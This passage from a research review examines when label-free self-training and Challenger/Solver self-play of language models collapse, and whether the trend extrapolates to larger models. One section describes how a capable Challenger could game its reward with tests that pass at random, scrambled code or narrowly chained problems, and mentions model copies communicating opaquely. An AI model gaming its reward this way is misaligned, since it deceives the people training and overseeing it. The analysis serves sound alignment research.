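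The starting model also mattered under another kind of self-assigned reward. He et al. had Qwen3-1.7B check its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The instruction-tuned version improved with both checking prompts they tried, but the base version improved with only one. With the better prompt, the 1.7B and 4B base models both kept improving over runs of at least 500 steps, so changing the reward removed the collapse at both sizes for at least that long.

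### How far the settings move the onset

In tuning experiments on Qwen3-1.7B by He and colleagues, the training settings changed the timing of collapse a great deal, though they did not prevent it. The claim in their abstract that collapse timing is "determined by model prior rather than engineering choices" is therefore too strong.

Changing the training settings shifted when a single 1.7B model collapsed by much more than the 103-step gap between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. With 32 sampled answers per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data, about 272 steps. The most stable combination of settings delayed collapse to around step 1,000.

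Sampling more answers per problem can reinforce a model's errors, because the vote more reliably picks the model's most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. In Ding's two-answer model, training pushes the model toward an answer with a 60% probability about twice as hard with nine samples as with three, and nearly four times as hard with 33.

The mini-batch size had an even larger effect. A mini-batch is the part of a batch that the model uses for one update. By default, He and colleagues set both the batch and the mini-batch to 64 problems, so the model made one update before writing new answers. With a mini-batch of 1, it made 64 updates before writing new answers, and it collapsed within 20 steps. They think stale rewards caused the collapse, because the later updates use votes from an earlier version of the model.

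The number of updates could also be responsible. Twenty steps with a mini-batch of 1 contain 1,280 updates, while the default run collapsed after 280 steps of one update each. The run with the small mini-batch may therefore have lasted longer when measured in updates. Comparing runs with the same total number of updates would show how much harm the stale rewards do.

The table also gives 172 steps for the same model with a mini-batch of 1, compared with 20 in the tuning experiment. The tuning experiment may count steps until the first visible collapse, while the table may count steps until near-total failure. The batch size may differ too, since the cost calculation for the table uses 32 problems per step. Whatever the reason, the two figures differ by a factor of more than eight, so comparing step counts from different experiments is risky.

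A later collapse does not always mean better performance. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the answers more varied, kept training stable for longer than the default of 1.0 did but lowered the best performance. Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the model sharpen quickly and become unstable.

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7B model on four collections of mathematics problems, for one pass each. The model collapsed on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not on the two smaller ones. At 64 problems per step, however, one pass takes about 125 steps for the smallest collection and 875 for the largest, so the smaller collections may have looked safe only because training ended sooner. This is weaker evidence about dataset size than their experiment that used 600 updates for every set.

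### One model in both R-Zero roles

R-Zero normally trains the Challenger and the Solver as separate copies. Huang and colleagues also tried a version, Single-R-Zero, in which one 4B model played both roles with shared parameters.

| Average mathematics score, 4B (%) | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Challenger and Solver | 42.6 | 48.06 | 48.44 | **49.12** | 46.52 |
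| One shared model | 42.6 | **47.31** | 46.95 | 45.57 | 43.89 |

Sharing parameters moved the peak from the third iteration to the first. R-Zero's size comparison shows the same shift between the 4B and 0.6B models, but here the Solver's parameter count did not change. The decline is also clearer than in any of the standard runs, because the score fell at three checkpoints in a row. By the fourth iteration, the shared model had kept 28% of its best gain, while the standard Solver had kept 60%.

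Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it answers problems it wrote itself. The pseudo-labels were less accurate than the standard version's at every iteration, which is consistent with this.

Extra updates are probably not the whole explanation. If the shared model made the usual five Challenger updates as well as 15 Solver updates per iteration, it had made 40 by the end of the second iteration, and the standard Solver was still improving at 45. The two kinds of update may also conflict. The Challenger is rewarded for problems that divide the Solver's answers, while the Solver is rewarded for agreement, so with shared parameters each update can interfere with the effects of the other. Training a separate Challenger but giving the Solver problems from its own latest version would help show whether the cause is the shared parameters or the self-written problems.

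They reported this version only at 4B and for one series of scores, so their results don't show whether a larger model would handle both roles better.

### What changes along with size

Starting accuracy is the hardest factor to separate from size. Among R-Zero's four Qwen3 models, starting scores rose with size, so any advantage of the larger models could come from their higher starting scores. One comparison across model families favours size as the explanation. OctoThinker-3B started at 26.6%, below Qwen3-1.7B, but was still improving at the third iteration, when Qwen3-1.7B had already peaked. However, the two models also had different training data, and OctoThinker-3B improved much more slowly.

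Whether starting accuracy should count as a confound depends on the question. For a developer choosing between a 4B and an 8B model, starting accuracy is part of the effect of size, because the larger model comes with the better start. To find out whether the extra parameters themselves delay collapse, a researcher has to hold starting accuracy fixed. R-Zero's size comparison could be right about the practical question and still provide little evidence on the causal one.

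Pretraining data can also differ, even within a family. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 show how much can change between generations, even at similar sizes and from the same developer. In a comparison between an old small model and a new large one, all of those changes would look like effects of size.

Contamination, where test or training problems appeared in a model's pretraining data, could produce a false size effect. Larger models memorise more text, so they might reproduce more of the leaked answers, vote correctly more often and appear to resist collapse. He and colleagues mention possible contamination as a reason to test several model families. They also trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 public problems of the 2024 AIME, using only majority votes. Afterwards the 1.5B model's accuracy was 11.6 points higher than its original majority vote over 1,024 answers, and the 7B model's was 17.3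 points higher. The larger model may have been better at improving itself, or it may have memorised more about a well-known competition.

Using one learning rate for every size may make the comparison unfair. Huang and colleagues list a single rate of one millionth, which is also the default in the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues. Developers often choose lower rates for larger models, because the same rate can change a larger model's outputs more. If that happened here, the larger models in the majority-vote runs may have collapsed first because each update changed them more. The same bias would make R-Zero's late 4B peak more impressive. Neither team reports how much each update changed models of each size, so the direction of the bias is a guess.

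### An experiment that isolates parameter count

A controlled experiment would start with at least four sizes from one family of models, all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia meets that condition, but its older models would probably solve too few mathematics problems for their votes to be useful. Researchers might have to train a new family or give every model in an existing one the same extra mathematics training.

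They would then match the starting models. A larger model usually reaches the smaller one's accuracy at some point during pretraining, so a checkpoint saved then could serve as the comparison. It should match the smaller model in test score and in vote accuracy and entropy on the training problems. Also running the larger model's final checkpoint would show how much a better start helps at a fixed size.

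All the models should train on the same new problems, written after their pretraining data was collected, with the same number of answers per problem and one update per batch. In a self-play version, every Solver should receive problems from the same Challenger. The researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each size in a run with correct answers. They should also measure how far each model drifts from its starting point, since slower drift alone could delay a collapse.

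The number of repeated runs also matters. Suppose the collapse step varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 20 steps. With three runs per size, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 16 steps, which is small enough to detect a gap of 103 steps but not one of 24. Ten runs per size would reduce the standard error to about nine steps. Every run should continue until test performance has clearly fallen, with frequent tests around the peak, so that the researchers can locate both the peak and the Model Collapse Step.

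If the larger models still peaked later after this matching, parameter count itself would be the likely cause. If the gap disappeared for matched checkpoints but returned for final checkpoints, the larger models would last longer because they start out better. A small model could then gain much of the same resistance to collapse through distillation or better pretraining data.

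## Can the trend be extrapolated to much larger models?

The R-Zero peaks come from too few models, too close together in size, to show when a much larger model would peak. Three simple curves through the results at 0.6B and 4B predict that a 400B model would peak after about 5, 8 or 43 iterations. A very capable Challenger might also reverse the trend by finding ways to earn its reward without teaching the Solver anything.

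### Fitting curves to the R-Zero peaks

Huang and colleagues' 0.6B model peaked at iteration 1 and their 4B model at iteration 3. If N is the number of parameters in billions, each of these formulas gives those two values:

- a straight line in the logarithm of size, 1 + 1.054 ln(N/0.6)
- a power law, (N/0.6)^0.579
- a curve that levels off, 4.64N/(N + 2.18)

On the straight line, the peak comes 2.4 iterations later for each tenfold increase in model size. Under the power law, the same increase multiplies the peak iteration by 3.8. On the third curve, the peak never comes later than iteration 4.64.

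| Predicted peak iteration | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B | 400B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| Power law | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 43 |
| Levelling curve | 1 | 2.0 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The 1.7B model peaked at iteration 2, which doesn't help to choose between the curves because all three predict a peak that rounds to 2. Its test average at iteration 2 was only 0.01 points higher than at iteration 1, but that small difference has a large effect on the power law's prediction. Fitted to all three points by least squares, the line predicts a peak at 7.8 iterations for a 400B model, and the power law predicts 45. If the 1.7B model had peaked at iteration 1 instead, the predictions would be 7.3 and 32.

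The endpoints are also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues tested each model only once per iteration. If the true peaks were at 1.5 and 2.5 iterations, the line would predict 5 iterations at 400B and the power law would predict 9. If the true peaks were at 0.5 and 3.5, the line would predict 11 and the power law would predict 394.

Li and colleagues' results place R-Zero's 8B peak at iteration 3 or 4, which roughly matches all three curves. A 32B run of a dozen iterations would be much more informative, since the power law puts its peak at iteration 10 and the other two curves put it at 4 or 5. But any such curve assumes that larger models peak later. UCoder's results show the reverse order, and the same kind of line through them would put a 400B model's peak before the end of the first iteration.

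### Later peaks and larger gains

Even if larger models did peak later, they wouldn't necessarily improve more. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, the 4B model gained 7.4 points over three iterations and the 8B model gained 5.1. In their checkpoint scores, the 0.6B model peaked first but gained the most, 10.6 points. The 1.7B and 4B models peaked an iteration apart but both gained 6.5 points.

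These gains show that the peak iteration is a poor guide to how much self-training improves a model. They don't show that smaller models are better learners, because smaller models start with lower scores and have more room to improve.

Most of the gain also comes early. The 4B model made 84% of its improvement in the first iteration. Suppose a 400B model also gained 5.5 points in its first iteration, and each later gain was half the one before. It would have gained 10.96 points after 8 iterations and 11.00 after 43. The peaks predicted by the line and the power law are 35 iterations apart, but those extra iterations would add only 0.04 points.

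### Why scale might help

A larger model usually starts with more accurate votes, so self-training should reinforce fewer errors. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the starting model's ability strongly affects stability. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B both improved under most of the self-assigned rewards it tested, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest reasoner, got worse from the start under all of them. These results support the argument about starting ability but not a rule about size, because a 1.7B model succeeded where an 8B model from another family failed. The results for successful runs also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how long the improvement would have lasted.

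R-Zero contains a small piece of evidence that the 8B model did last longer than the 4B model. Huang and colleagues further trained the checkpoint from each iteration on human-labelled data. The 4B model then scored 50.55, 51.34 and 49.62, so its third checkpoint was a worse starting point than its second. The 8B model's scores rose each time, from 54.92 to 55.62 to 56.84. Each model has only one series of scores, but the 4B model's 1.7-point drop is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring checkpoints in the original comparison.

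They also removed the instruction to write only mathematics problems. The 8B model's mathematics average rose by 0.5 points, while the 4B model's fell by 0.3. They interpret this as a sign that the method scales with capacity, but the evidence is weak because the 8B model's whole gain came from one test, AMC.

Larger models may also be better at checking their own work, but in Song and colleagues' experiment, the 72B model's improvement lasted no more rounds than the 7B model's.

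The choice of reward can matter more than any plausible effect of size. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares ways of training Qwen3-1.7B without labels. With INTUITOR, a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own answers, performance peaked at step 40 and eventually fell below the starting score on MATH-500. Training with a combination of rewards and a penalty that slows entropy loss stayed stable for all 200 steps. INTUITOR also failed on Qwen2.5-7B, which collapsed completely instead of declining gradually. A curve fitted to peaks under one reward would be of little use for predicting peaks under another, even for the same model.

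### When the Challenger can win without teaching

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that self-play between a Challenger and a Solver has a problem that self-play in Go and chess does not. In those games, a player can win only by playing better than its opponent, so both sides have an incentive to keep learning. A Challenger aims to write problems of a certain difficulty, which it can do without writing anything worth learning from.

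Their own system uses one model in both roles. As the Challenger, it inserts bugs into real software projects, and as the Solver, it tries to fix them. If the Solver fixes a bug in a share s of its eight attempts, the Challenger earns 1 − 1.8s. It earns −0.8 if no attempt succeeds, and −1 if the bug fails the system's validity checks. When each attempt has a probability p of success, the Challenger's average reward for a valid bug is

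1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8.

This is highest when p is about 0.26, so the Challenger does best with bugs that the Solver fixes about a quarter of the time, whatever kind of bugs they are.

A sufficiently capable Challenger could set that rate itself. If it controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give consistent results doesn't prevent this, because the test can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the Solver's code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different attempts still pass or fail by chance. If the original program must pass, the Challenger can add an exception for it.

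Fixed tests would not stop it either, because the Challenger could put the random failure in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that the Solver couldn't find it. The Solver can't raise its success rate in any of these cases, so it learns nothing, while the Challenger earns the highest reward available. Wei and colleagues call this the dominant Challenger.

They also describe a "tunnel-vision" Challenger, which needs much less freedom. It finds one feature that controls difficulty and keeps adjusting it. For example, it could join several similar problems and require the Solver to get them all right. If the Solver gets each one right 80% of the time, it will get a chain of six right 26% of the time. When the Solver improves to 90%, the Challenger can use a chain of 13, which brings the success rate to 25%. The problems stay at nearly the ideal difficulty, but the Solver only ever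 practises one skill.

R-Zero seems even more exposed, because nothing outside the model checks that a problem has an answer. Its Challenger's reward is highest when half the Solver's answers agree, so it could generate a question that calls for an arbitrary choice between two options. Training would eventually make the Solver favour one of them, but the Challenger could then generate another such question in different words.

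This argument is a reason not to extend the R-Zero trend to much larger models. A 0.6B or 4B Challenger may be too weak to find these strategies, while a much larger one might find them and make the peak come earlier. Nobody has measured whether this would happen, or at what model size. Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent Challenger might not use the dominant strategy if it didn't understand its situation. The tunnel-vision strategy is probably the more realistic danger, since a Challenger could drift into it by trial and error.

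In their own experiment, removing the Challenger's reward for difficulty, which was based on the Solver's success rate, made almost no difference, probably because a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to learn much from. That Challenger was therefore unlikely to exploit the reward, but a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might learn to.

Their remedies all limit self-play. They recommend basing problems on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping the Challenger close to its original instructions so that it doesn't settle into a narrow strategy. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps training on human language, because two copies of a model could communicate well in a way people don't understand. These measures seem sensible, but adopting them means giving up the hope that a Challenger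 and a Solver could keep improving indefinitely with no outside material.

### Evidence from large and long runs

Three large or long runs avoided a lasting collapse, but all three used rewards from outside the model. They are Wei and colleagues' software experiment and the runs reported in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

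| Run | Parameters | Source of the reward | Length | Did performance fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play SWE-RL (Wei and colleagues) | 32B | Software tests | 150 updates | No |
| Self-guided self-play (Bailey and colleagues) | 7B | Proof checker | 200 rounds | No |
| Ring-Zero (Tang and colleagues) | 1 trillion | Reference answers | Three stages of reinforcement learning and one round of self-distillation | Slightly, in the last stage |

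The 32B software model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It did better throughout than a version trained on human-prepared bug descriptions and tests. The gains are large compared with the evaluation noise, which Wei and colleagues estimate at about two points on SWE-bench Verified. But the run covered only one model size, and 150 updates may be too few to reveal a later decline.

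Self-guided self-play ran for many more rounds than R-Zero. Bailey and colleagues gave 3,323 theorems to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In each round, a Conjecturer, which has the same role as R-Zero's Challenger, wrote an easier problem related to each unsolved theorem. The Solver then attempted every problem eight times, and Lean checked the proofs. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity.

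The main measure was the share of theorems that the model had solved at least once, which can't fall. The chance of solving a theorem within eight attempts also rose steadily, which is a better sign of stability. By the end, the 7B model had solved more of the theorems than a 671B version of the same prover, but it had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, with training in between, while the larger model had four. That makes the comparison an unfair test of ability, but the result does show that a small model can keep improving for a long time with a reliable checker.

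When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer behaved much as the tunnel-vision argument predicts. More than 80% of its problems ended in several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. These endings also became nearly ten times as long. The Solver had more problems to train on but solved fewer of the original theorems.

However, the degenerate problems didn't cause a collapse. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the model would eventually solve 65.5% of the theorems without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which their estimates varied when they left out some of the data. With a checker to reject wrong proofs, the degenerate problems seem to have wasted training instead of making the model worse.

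The researchers expect larger models to do better because a larger Conjecturer should write better problems, but they kept model size fixed, so they did not test this. The method was also less "self-guided" than its name suggests, because the researchers repeatedly read the generated problems, looked for faults and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize those faults.

Ring-Zero is the largest of these experiments, but it isn't a label-free loop. Tang and colleagues compared the model's answers with reference answers, using fixed rules at first and later another language model as the judge. The "zero" means that they started reinforcement learning from a base model without first training it on human-written reasoning.

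In the first stage, the trillion-parameter model trained for 2,800 updates on one set of problems, then continued on harder ones. Tang and colleagues then collected its shortest correct solutions, had the model remove unnecessary steps, and retrained the original base model on the results. Two more stages of reinforcement learning followed. On the 2026 AIME, the score rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after retraining and 92.5% after the second stage.

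The third stage taught the model to adjust the length of its reasoning. With the same extension to the amount of text the model could handle, its AIME score fell slightly, from 93.2% to 91.4%. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of long, high-quality training problems and to interference from learning three answer lengths at once. Because the training task had changed, the drop doesn't show that the model had passed a natural peak.

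After the first stage, the trillion-parameter model also scored 19 points higher than a 104B version on the same test. This is evidence that scale raises performance, but not that it delays a decline. It is also unclear which size to use in the R-Zero formulas, because the model uses only 63 billion of its parameters for each token. The power law would predict a peak at 15 iterations for 63 billion parameters and 73 for a trillion.

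Other runs with the 104B model did collapse, even though they had reference answers. One program generated the answers and another calculated the updates, and small rounding differences made the two programs assign different probabilities to the same text. With the standard method, this gap grew until entropy fell to zero and the reward crashed within about 800 updates. An existing correction delayed the collapse until about update 2,700, and a new one kept training stable. None of the curves fitted to R-Zero could have predicted a failure like this, because it depended more on the training software than on the model's size.

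### Why an external verifier changes the problem

These successes relied on an external verifier, which removes the feedback that makes label-free loops dangerous, so they don't show that large label-free loops would be stable. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts at a problem, a majority vote rewards every attempt and training doesn't correct the error. A proof checker would reject them all, however confident the model is.

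The verifier's standard also stays the same as the model changes. Lean would still reject false proofs even if the Solver wrote more of them, whereas the votes in Shafayat and colleagues' runs got worse along with the model.

We can learn more about label-free loops from the failures in verified runs than from the successes. Narrow problems, falling entropy and numerical errors can all occur even when the rewards are correct, so a large label-free loop could have any of them as well as wrong votes. It would probably be harder to keep stable than a verified loop of the same size, though no experiment has compared the two at a trillion parameters.

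He and colleagues also look to external rewards to get past the limits of self-assigned ones, especially for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. External rewards work well for proofs and some programs, but they help much less with judging whether a research question is important or an essay is persuasive, because no program can determine either.

### Claims about recursive self-improvement

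Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then do the same work more effectively. Huang and colleagues describe self-evolving models as a scalable path toward superintelligence, and Wei and colleagues call their method a first step toward superintelligent software agents. For improvement to keep accelerating, each round would have to make the next one more productive, but in R-Zero's 4B run, gains shrank well before performance fell.

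If larger models peaked later, that would be weak evidence for recursive self-improvement. It would mean that a label-free loop could run for longer before causing harm, not that its gains would compound. The loop also changes only one model's weights. It doesn't design a better network, find new data or correct mistakes in its own training method.

In AI-assisted research, models write code, propose changes and run experiments, while people choose the goals and use outside tests to decide what to keep. If a model suggests a harmful change, a fall in test performance can reveal it, and the researchers can go back to the previous version. The collapse of majority-vote training is therefore not a good argument that AI-assisted research must soon stall.

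The large runs illustrate how much this outside direction matters. Bailey and colleagues noticed that the problems were becoming convoluted and changed the Guide's instructions. Tang and colleagues traced a collapse to rounding errors and corrected the training method. AI systems may increasingly do such work themselves, but how well they could do it is a different question from how many rounds a model can train on its own votes.

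Outside tests are limited too, because they cover only some of what researchers care about and a model can learn to score well on them without becoming more capable in general. Research results can also take months to check. If a laboratory responded by letting the same models propose experiments, judge the results and choose the next training data, it would remove much of the protection that separates AI-assisted research from a label-free loop.
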